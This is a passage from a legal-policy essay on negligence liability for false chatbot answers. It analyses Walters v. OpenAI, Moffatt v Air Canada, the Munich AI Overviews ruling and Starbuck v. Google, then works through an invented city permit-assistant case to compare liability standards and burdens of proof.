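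Economists usually answer that people gain from such a rule over time. In the example with the 50-cent errors, a user who asks 1,000 questions would pay $20 for the check and avoid $15 of losses, so she is $5 better off without it. This argument is persuasive if the same people get the savings and bear the losses, and if no single error is ruinous. It fails for the job applicant, who may never have used the chatbot. It also fails for the callers to the public helpline who don't speak English, if they get most of the wrong answers while everyone else gets the savings.

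Another reply is that whether victims should be compensated is a separate question from whether the developer took enough care. Under strict liability, the developer would still skip the 2-cent check and make the same errors, because compensating the victims of the extra errors would cost it only 1.5 cents per answer. Someone who objects to victims bearing the losses from these errors therefore has a reason to prefer strict liability or insurance, but no reason to call the errors reasonably avoidable.

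This reply leaves out that, under strict liability, a chatbot's developer would pay for the harm of wrong answers but receive only a small part of the benefit of right ones. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the user and earns the developer 1 cent, while a wrong answer costs the user $3. The user would want the chatbot to answer whenever it is more than 75% sure. A developer that had to pay the $3 would lose money unless the chatbot was more than 99.7% sure, so it would have the chatbot refuse many questions that users would want it to answer. Under a negligence rule that used the 75% threshold, the chatbot could answer those questions without exposing the developer to a penalty.

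The job applicant gets nothing from those extra answers. Legislators could reasonably make developers compensate outsiders like him for every false accusation, while using the negligence test for claims by users who share in the benefits.

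## Proving avoidability in court

In most negligence cases, the person who sues has to prove that the defendant was careless. Someone harmed by a chatbot's false answer therefore has to show that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done, even though the developer holds most of the relevant records. Court rulings up to 2026 differ widely in what each side had to prove.

### Walters v. OpenAI

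On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation on whose board he sat, had just filed it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and couldn't read documents. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described accusations of embezzlement against the foundation's treasurer. When he asked once more, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never held that job.

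Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In May 2025, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted that he suffered no harm.

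Only the second ground concerns avoidability. Under Georgia law, even a private individual must prove at least ordinary negligence. The court judges this by what a reasonable publisher with the profession's usual skill and experience would have done. OpenAI cited an earlier Georgia decision that the profession largely sets this standard and that an expert normally provides the evidence of it. OpenAI hired an expert, who reported that all language models can make such mistakes and that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce them.

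Walters offered no expert of his own. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), he said that OpenAI had not denied negligence, although a section of OpenAI's brief did deny it. The court found no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less.

Walters argued mainly that OpenAI was at fault for offering ChatGPT despite knowing that it invents facts. OpenAI had warned users of this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone on Earth. The court rejected the argument because it would amount to strict liability. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), law students and a supervisor at New York University, had raised the same objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which supported neither side. They warned that Walters's argument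 would make releasing any chatbot negligent.

The court was right about this argument, but Walters could have made a narrower one. ChatGPT had already told Riehl that it couldn't open links, so it had the information needed to detect that its claim to have reviewed the document was false, much as Copilot had the date of the pope's death. An expert could have tested whether a simple check would have made ChatGPT repeat its refusal when Riehl entered the link again, and whether other chatbots of the time repeated their refusals in the same situation.

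Musser and colleagues wanted the court to look for this kind of evidence. They suggested two ways to prove negligence:

- Before release, the developer failed to adopt a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the statement. Georgia's product law requires the alternative to have been technically feasible and marketable at the time.
- After release, the developer failed to supervise the system, for example by not filtering out a false claim that it could have blocked.

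They doubted that OpenAI could have prevented the statements about Walters. That doubt is reasonable for invented facts in general, but less so for this error, because ChatGPT had responded correctly to the same link moments earlier.

Riehl and Walters entered the same words again the next day and couldn't reproduce the accusation. OpenAI used this to argue that the error was a momentary slip. But if each tried only once, two runs without the error can't rule out an error rate as high as 78%. An answer that accused somebody else would also have counted as a failure to reproduce, so a replay is useful for judging avoidability only if someone records whether the new answers were true.

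The ruling is a weak precedent on negligence. The court had two other reasons to dismiss the case, and it held that Walters was a public figure, who must prove more than negligence. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks such a poor case can offer only limited insight into when developers are liable.

### Whether leading the industry is enough

The court accepted the expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce errors. According to AEI, an American think tank, the ruling gives all developers a reason to make similar efforts. Goldman objects that OpenAI is so dominant it essentially sets its own standard. It would then always meet that standard, while smaller companies with fewer resources might not.

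AEI's argument is more convincing for companies that are behind. A company already ahead gains nothing in court from improving further, so the ruling gives it little reason to. Learned Hand's decision about the tugs without radios avoids this problem because it lets a court find a whole industry careless.

Evidence that a company leads its field is also too general to settle a dispute about one statement. A hospital with the best survival rate in the country is still negligent if a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. OpenAI's expert described training on large amounts of data and correction by human reviewers, but neither explains why ChatGPT claimed to have read a document that it couldn't open.

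"Leading" is also ambiguous. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy but a very high hallucination rate, so its developer could have called it the leader, and a competitor could have called it one of the worst at avoiding falsehoods.

If a developer leads its industry, that suggests nobody had a better general method, which is good evidence against a claim that the developer should have used one. It is poor evidence against a claim that the developer left out a specific check that would have been easy to add. Walters made neither claim, so the court had nothing to weigh against the expert's testimony.

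The court also treated OpenAI's warnings as a sign of care. Warnings can reduce harm by prompting readers to check an answer, and Riehl did check. But they don't make a false statement harder for the system to detect.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia reached the opposite result with much less evidence. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. But the airline didn't accept applications after the journey, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with this rule.

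The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The airline argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The tribunal applied a fixed standard. It didn't compare the chatbot with other airlines' chatbots or consider what the technology could do, and Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal came close to treating the wrong answer as proof of carelessness, although Air Canada had a chance to describe its precautions and didn't take it.

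The two rulings are compatible because the errors were so different. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could easily have given them to the chatbot, whereas OpenAI could not have prepared a correct answer about every lawsuit. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on the answer and lost money, while Walters was an outsider who admitted he had lost nothing. A fixed standard is easiest to justify when a company's chatbot describes the company's own business.

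### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A Munich court held Google responsible for a falsehood without having to decide whether the company had been careless. In January 2026, a publishing house found that searching for its name with the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The overviews included accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The publisher said that Google had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

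The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Google had argued that it was merely displaying other people's information. German courts normally hold search engines responsible for such material only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation.

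The court refused to apply this rule. It reasoned that an overview combines its sources into a new account and can make assertions found in none of them (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, 2026). Search engines have lighter duties because the internet would be unusable without them, but users can manage without overviews because they still have the links. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court also reasoned that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy when no website had made the false claim.

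According to the German broadcaster DW, Google also argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that an overview is a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable.

Fault didn't matter because the publisher sought an order to stop the statements rather than damages. The German Civil Code allows such orders even against someone who took every precaution. A claim for damages would normally require intent or negligence, so a court would have to decide whether Google could reasonably have avoided the error.

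According to the Munich file, the same kind of search after the complaint produced overviews with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google's system could therefore give a more accurate answer, at least by then. That doesn't prove it could have done so in January, but Google would have to explain what had changed.

In American federal courts, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. But she can use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it was. In chatbot cases, this exception may matter more than the rule, since developers often argue that nobody could have prevented the error.

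Vetrugno says that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have taken a similar view of AI-generated statements under various German laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The Munich case can't reach that court because the judgment was an interim injunction, which Google can challenge only before the higher regional court in Munich. The Hamm appeal is therefore more likely to settle whether companies are directly responsible for what their AI systems write. Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for what the system says. The Munich ruling supports this for orders to stop making false statements, but doesn't establish when a company owes damages.

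### Starbuck v. Google and notice of earlier errors

The American activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI made between August and October 2025. They include false accusations of rape, a criminal record he doesn't have and a former wife who doesn't exist. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, but in July 2026 the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true, as judges must at this stage, and considered only whether he could conceivably win.

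For this motion, both sides agreed that Starbuck is a public figure. He will therefore have to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This depends on the state of mind of the people responsible. A developer that carelessly left out an easy check would be negligent but would not necessarily have acted with actual malice. The case may therefore end without a ruling on what a reasonable developer would have done.

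Starbuck's best argument is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee then contacted him. He complained again in February 2024. Two letters he sent in July and August 2025 reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements.

All 22 statements date from 2025, and Adams treated Bard's earlier errors only as possible evidence of what Google knew. Google's spokesperson, however, said the case mostly concerned Bard's errors, which Google had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the claims as being about Bard.

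Adams had not seen the letters, but she held that they might have identified the same false statements and reached people who could have corrected them, which was enough for the case to continue. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and because nobody had warned OpenAI about the false accusation. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them.

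Notice matters under a negligence standard too, because it makes an error easier to avoid. Before a complaint, a developer has to guard against false claims about anyone, but afterwards it knows the person's name and the specific claim to block. Musser and colleagues mention an Australian mayor who threatened to sue because ChatGPT kept saying that he had been convicted of bribery, a claim OpenAI then filtered out. They argue that a developer that can block a specific falsehood but ignores a credible complaint about it could even meet the test for actual malice.

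A complaint about one falsehood is weaker evidence that the developer should have prevented a different one. Google couldn't have known from Bard's error in 2023 that a later model would invent a shooting. But repeated inventions about the same person suggest a problem with how the system handles his name. Google could reasonably have required a source for any criminal accusation against him and checked that the source existed.

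Developers need time to investigate complaints before blocking a statement, and may ask for evidence, because some people will try to suppress the truth. A politician with a real conviction could send the same letter as one who was never convicted. But three weeks, the time Google took to ask the Munich publisher for more information, seems too long for an accusation of fraud. Google could have hidden the overview while it investigated, since users would still have had the ordinary search results.

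Google also argued that Starbuck's complaint should have said how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority for requiring this in a complaint. In a negligence case, Starbuck would probably have to answer the question by trial, and he could give a much better answer after seeing Google's records.

### Choi's three standards

These rulings leave open which standard courts should apply when the law does require negligence. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi considers three options: ordinary reasonable care, a professional standard, and strict liability. Under ordinary reasonable care, a court can find a common practice careless. Under a professional standard, which courts apply to doctors, the court mostly defers to the customs of the profession, and a defendant is not liable if competent colleagues would have accepted the decision.

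Courts defer to a profession when its services are essential, mistakes can do severe harm, and experts can't agree on a single correct practice. Without this deference, doctors might refuse difficult patients. Choi thought in 2024 that AI was not yet essential enough for the same deference, and favoured strict liability for the time being. Under Choi's approach, courts would move to negligence as AI became part of ordinary life, and reserve the professional standard for contested judgments.

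The Georgia court applied something close to the professional standard because Georgia's defamation law already judges publishers by their profession. The court didn't have to decide whether AI developers deserve the same deference as journalists or doctors.

Courts should probably defer less to the customs of AI developers than to those of doctors. Doctors must train for years and hold a licence, and their colleagues can end their careers. AI developers face no comparable control, and a few companies make most of the leading models. If their customs set the standard, those companies can decide together how careful they have to be, even without an explicit agreement.

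Choi's division is still useful because building one chatbot involves both contested judgments and settled basics. Experts disagree about how often a model should decline to answer, so a court might accept any reasonable choice. But no serious expert would defend a chatbot that claims to have read a document it couldn't open, so ordinary care is the better standard for that error. Strict liability would have made both kinds of error easier to sue over, but it would also have required courts to accept the argument that the Georgia court rejected.

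### Technical standards as evidence

Published technical standards could supply the evidence that Walters lacked. If a recognised standard required chatbots to say when they can't open a link, a plaintiff could point to it instead of paying an expert to describe good practice. American courts generally treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, because a developer may have a good reason to depart from a standard or may be careless despite following it.

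The weight a standard deserves depends on what it covers and who wrote it. Many standards describe procedures, such as documenting risks or appointing someone to review them. A developer can follow all of these and still release a chatbot that invents court cases. Compliance is stronger evidence if the standard required a test for the type of error in dispute and the chatbot passed it. It is weaker if the developers wrote the standard themselves and set it at a level they all already met.

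Standards also go out of date, as NIST's limit for scanners did, and leading chatbots can change several times in one year. A court should therefore give more weight to a developer's violation of a standard than to its compliance with one. Precautions that experts considered basic three years ago are probably still basic, but a list that was complete then probably leaves some out now.

A company's own rules can be evidence too. If a developer's policy required its staff to test every new model for false accusations, and they skipped the test, a plaintiff could argue that the developer itself considered the test worthwhile. But courts shouldn't treat every broken internal rule as negligence, because companies would then write fewer and weaker rules.

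### Logs, old models and internal tests

To prove that an error was avoidable, a plaintiff first needs a record of the statement. In *Walters*, both sides had the complete conversation. The Munich publisher had copies of the overviews, which mattered because Google's system later produced different ones. Someone who learns of an AI system's false accusation through an acquaintance may have no record of it.

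Starbuck has weak evidence of how widely the alleged falsehoods spread. He alleges that Google's AI produced an answer stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't call the system unreliable and then rely on its answers. Adams let the allegation stand because it was at least possible, but a chatbot ordinarily can't see how many people have received an answer, so Google's own records would be far better evidence.

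Courts can order companies to keep and disclose such records. In a copyright case, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. He later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised conversations, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI had raised privacy concerns and offered only the results of searches through the logs.

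If a false statement is about one person, searching all the logs for that person's name would usually be better than drawing a large random sample. A random sample of 20 million conversations has about an 82% chance of missing a falsehood that appears in one conversation in 100 million. The search would find it and expose fewer unrelated conversations.

Plaintiffs also need access to the version of the model that produced the falsehood. Riehl used a version of GPT-3.5, and testing a current model would reveal little about what that version could do. Developers should keep each released model, with its instructions, filters and settings, for as long as people can still sue over it. If a system searches the web, they should also keep the pages it retrieved for each answer. Storing a model costs very little compared with training it, but keeping every conversation for years would put users'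 privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary logs on a schedule and keep those that someone has complained about.

Internal tests may be the most important evidence, because they can show that a developer knew about a type of error, tried a precaution that worked, and decided against using it. Walters complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation. That information could have shown what was feasible and how much it cost.

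Developers may run fewer tests if plaintiffs can use the results against them, which is another reason to judge developers by what ordinary testing would have revealed. Judges can protect trade secrets by letting only the lawyers and experts see the test results.

### Whether the developer should bear the burden of proof

Even with better access to records, many cases will remain uncertain, and the side with the burden of proof will lose them. Suppose 100 people sue over false answers, and the developer could reasonably have avoided 60 of those answers. If the plaintiffs have to prove that an error was avoidable, and can do so in only 15 cases, the developer escapes liability for 45 avoidable errors. If the developer has to prove that an error was unavoidable, and can do so for 30 of the other 40, it pays for 10 errors that it couldn't reasonably have avoided. Shifting the burden leads to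 fewer wrong verdicts here because the developer has better evidence.

Shifting the burden of proof completely to the developer could instead make it pay for errors it couldn't reasonably have avoided. It is hard to prove that no reasonable precaution would have worked, since a plaintiff can always suggest another one. If the developer could prove this in only 5 of the 40 cases where the error was unavoidable, it would pay for the other 35. A complete shift could come close to the strict liability that the Georgia court rejected.

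Negligence law already allows a more limited shift. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking below. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but the English judges held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the owner to explain.

Most chatbot falsehoods don't by themselves suggest carelessness, because even a careful developer's chatbot will sometimes be wrong about an obscure fact. But a carefully built chatbot will rarely contradict a document in the conversation, or claim to have opened a link after saying it couldn't. A court could reasonably infer carelessness from errors like these unless the developer explained them.

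Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if an injured person presents a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. In 2022, the European Commission proposed disclosure rules and presumptions for negligence claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

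Legislators could adapt this approach to false statements. The plaintiff would have to prove that the system made the statement and that it was false, and name a precaution that would probably have prevented it. The developer would then have to produce the relevant records and show that the precaution would not have worked or would have cost too much. If the developer had destroyed or withheld those records, the court would presume that the error was avoidable. Walters would still have lost on harm, but he would have had a reason to ask about the link.

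The cost of expert evidence would matter most in small claims. An expert who could replay a disputed exchange on several old models might charge many times the 650 dollars that Moffatt recovered. Tribunals could instead let claimants use public test results or a replay run by a regulator, and require the company to explain the error if the results suggest it was easy to avoid.

Each company should have to keep records of the parts of the system it controls. Air Canada could be expected to keep its chatbot's instructions and the fare rules it supplied, but a small airline that rents a model can't preserve the model itself. The developer that runs the model should preserve it, and should have to disclose what it has kept even when the lawsuit is against the airline.

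## One false answer judged under each standard

This section uses an invented case. A city runs a permit assistant on an older AI model and has switched off the model's web search. A shopkeeper asks whether she needs a permit for a sign on the pavement outside her shop, and the assistant says she doesn't. The city began requiring one four months earlier and lists the requirement on its website. She puts the sign out, and an inspector fines her $250.

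New York City had a real chatbot of this kind until early 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it told business owners they could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law forbids this. The city released the chatbot in 2023, so a recent change in the law can't explain the error. The pavement sign is harder to judge.

### What the replays show

The assistant made a clear, unhedged claim that was false but would have been true five months earlier. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this stale recall and distinguishes it from confabulation, where the model gives an answer that was never true. An obvious precaution against stale recall is to give the assistant a current source.

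A judge runs the shopkeeper's question through the same model 20 times without search and 20 times with search of the pages available that day. The model is wrong 17 times without search and once with it. Ten similar systems, with their usual settings, answer the question 20 times each and are wrong in 30 of the 200 answers. Trained clerks get 4% of such questions wrong.

Search is less effective in some real tests. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked two models 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' training. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time without search and 47% with it, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 24% and 63% of the time. Both models reached 83% to 87% when the researchers' system gave them the version of the law in force on the relevant date. A real city might do better to supply its current rules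 directly than to rely on search.

### Three verdicts

Under the fixed standard, the falsehood was reasonably avoidable, whatever the model was capable of. A competent clerk would have checked the city's website, and clerks who answer such questions are right 96% of the time.

If the city had instead adopted the clerks' 4% as a numerical limit, the assistant would clearly fail with search off. It might pass or fail with search on, because one error in 20 replays is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

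Under the model-relative standard, the verdict depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the model as the city ran it, without search, the judge would probably excuse the error. The three right answers don't show that the model knew the new rule, since a guess can easily be right on a yes-or-no question. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right in the German test, but Prior and colleagues report that its legal reasoning never earned full marks.

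Before accepting this excuse, the judge should run the replay again with the date added to the question, because models sometimes have information about a change and still answer from the old rules. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on a 2025 reform that cut Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the models had information about the reform, but when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. If a date had the same effect on the permit assistant, the assistant would be at fault even without search, since the city could have added a date to every question with almost no effort. Suppose that the date makes no difference here.

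If the system includes the search tool, it could have avoided the falsehood, because it answered correctly in 19 of 20 replays with search on. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's instructions for businesses that build on Claude, describes search as a tool that the business adds to its request. Search could therefore be considered either an optional extra or a part of the product that the city left out.

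It makes more sense to count it. A driver who leaves her glasses at home can't ask a court to judge her by what she could see without them. The excuse would be stronger if the older model had no search tool and the city would have had to build one. The shopkeeper's complaint would then be that the city chose an unsuitable model, which a purely model-relative standard doesn't cover.

The falsehood was reasonably avoidable under the state-of-the-art standard, since similar systems gave the right answer in 85% of replays. A judge who requires almost all similar systems to avoid the error, as Evans and colleagues suggest, would also need to know how the 30 errors were distributed. If two systems made all of them, the other eight were right every time. The case against the assistant is weaker if each system made three, because then every system sometimes misled people.

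### Whether search was worth its cost

All three verdicts assume that the precaution was worth taking. By Learned Hand's formula, the judge should compare the cost of searching with the harm it prevents. One question in 500 turns on a recent rule change, search reduces the error rate on those questions from 85% to 5%, and each error costs $250:

0.002 × 0.80 × $250 = $0.40

Search therefore saves 40 cents per question and costs 1 cent. Even if the true error rates were 62% without search and 25% with it, which the replays can't rule out, search would save about 19 cents.

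The 1-cent search fee is realistic. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows the same rate. The model also has to read the results, which adds to the cost. Companies bill for this by the token, a small chunk of text. In one Anthropic example, a single search comes with about 6,000 tokens of input, which would cost 1.2 cents at OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, so the full cost might be 2 to 7 cents, still far below 40 cents.

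The calculation also assumes that every wrong answer leads to a fine. If only one misinformed shopkeeper in ten were fined, search would save 4 cents per question, and the decision would be close at the higher costs. The judge should count the whole $250 as harm even though the city collects it. Otherwise the city could treat its assistant's mistakes as free, or even profit from them.

### Changing one fact at a time

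The table shows how the verdicts change if one fact is different. "At fault" means the assistant stated a falsehood it could reasonably have avoided.

| Change | Fixed | Model-relative, counting search | Model-relative, not counting search | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At fault | At fault | Excused | At fault |
| Search costs 50 cents | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |
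| Rule changed that morning, website out of date | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Answer clearly hedged | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| All ten comparators make the same error | At fault | At fault | Excused | Excused at first |

**Search costs 50 cents.** Searching for every question would now cost 10 cents more per question than it saves, so every verdict against the assistant would be reversed, except perhaps one based on a numerical limit set in advance, because the regulator would already have decided how much accuracy to require. If 1 question in 400 depended on a recent change, rather than 1 in 500, search would save exactly 50 cents per question.

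The verdicts change back if the city could have had the assistant search more selectively. The city knows which rules it has changed lately. Suppose 1 question in 20 concerns one of those rules, and the assistant searches only when answering those questions. The average cost falls to 2.5 cents per question, and the saving is still 40 cents. The assistant is excused only if the city had no cheaper method like this.

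If the rule had changed that morning and the website was out of date, the assistant, a clerk or a competing system would all have found the old rule if they had searched. No AI could have recognised the error from the information available, so the falsehood would not be reasonably avoidable under any of the standards the assistant had failed.

Search might even have made things worse. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models outdated documents about questions they had answered correctly on their own. Without being told to trust the documents, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%.

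The city is harder to excuse, because it made the rule and ran the website. It could have prepared the new page before the change took effect and stated on the old page when the rule would expire. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone had little effect on how models used old evidence. With an explicit statement of when the evidence stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. A private company that ran the assistant and relied on the city's page would have a good defence, but the city would not.

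**The answer was hedged.** Suppose the assistant had said, "You probably don't need one, but I can't check recent changes, so look at the city's permits page first." This claims much less and tells the shopkeeper how to find the right answer. A judge could reasonably find that the statement wasn't unacceptably likely to mislead her. If so, all the verdicts would reverse, because the judge wouldn't have to choose a benchmark.

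New York added a standing notice telling users not to treat its chatbot's answers as "legal or professional advice", but a notice like that wouldn't be enough. Answering "I don't think you need a permit" is only slightly better. The hedge might reduce the penalty, since Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood. In the German test, ChatGPT-5.1 didn't decline any of the 115 questions when it had to answer without search.

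**All ten comparators make the same error.** This doesn't change the verdict under the fixed standard or either version of the model-relative standard. Under the state-of-the-art standard, a simple comparison now excuses the assistant because no comparator did better.

The judge should also check whether the comparators get the answer right with search on. The assistant's replays with search on show that a system of the day could. If the comparators can too, the whole group neglected an easy precaution, as most tug owners did with radios. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* lists a New York federal case from 2000 that quotes Hand on "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." Search costs 1 cent and saves 40, so it is a good candidate for such a precaution, and the verdict would reverse again.

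Adding comparison models from more companies may not help. Manrique and colleagues found that, on Colombian law, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than with a Claude Sonnet model.

### Mistakes a judge could make

A judge could let later information into the replays. The search results might include a newspaper story about the shopkeeper's fine, which the judge could find in the list of pages the system retrieved. A comparator might also have learned the new rule from training done after the shopkeeper asked her question. If the comparator gives the new rule with search off, the judge should be suspicious and check which version ran. The developer's stated cutoff date can't rule this out, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a model's real cutoff can be up to a few months later, and this rule was only four months old.

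The judge might also be wrong to assume that a system with search switched on searched before answering. Claude decides when to search, and Anthropic says that Claude answers directly when a question seems to draw on stable knowledge. A question about pavement signs could easily seem to be that kind of question. *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that models with search can fail to notice that a question depends on the date. The judge could check the logs to see whether the assistant's one error with search on came from a run in which it never searched. If so, the city could probably have prevented that error too, by instructing the assistant to search for every permit question.

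The city's decision to switch off search caused most of the problem. The assistant was wrong 85% of the time with search off but only 5% of the time with it on, so the older model was good enough. A judge who compared the assistant only with the other systems, which were wrong 15% of the time, could mistakenly blame the company that made the model.

The clerks' 4% is a fair comparison only if they too answered questions about recently changed rules. If they answered ordinary permit questions, the judge would be comparing their overall record with the assistant's record on its hardest questions. Recent changes make the assistant wrong on only 0.002 × 85% = 0.17% of all questions, so its overall record could be better than theirs. The judge can check this by reading the questions the clerks received.

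The shopkeeper's $250 loss should be compared with $6.25, the cost of preventing one such error, because each search costs 1 cent and only about one in 625 would prevent an error. A sympathetic judge might instead compare the loss with the cost of a single search. That mistake doesn't change the verdict here, but it would if each search cost 50 cents. Preventing one error would then cost about $312, more than the $250 loss, and the judge would wrongly find the city at fault.

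Finally, the judge might make the mistake of testing search only on the shopkeeper's question. Search can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly, and 499 questions in 500 don't depend on a recent change. If search caused a new $250 error in just 1 in 1,000 of those, it would do about 25 cents of harm per question and cancel more than half of the 40-cent saving. A reader could spot the mistake by checking the list of test questions, which would include none about rules that had stayed the same.
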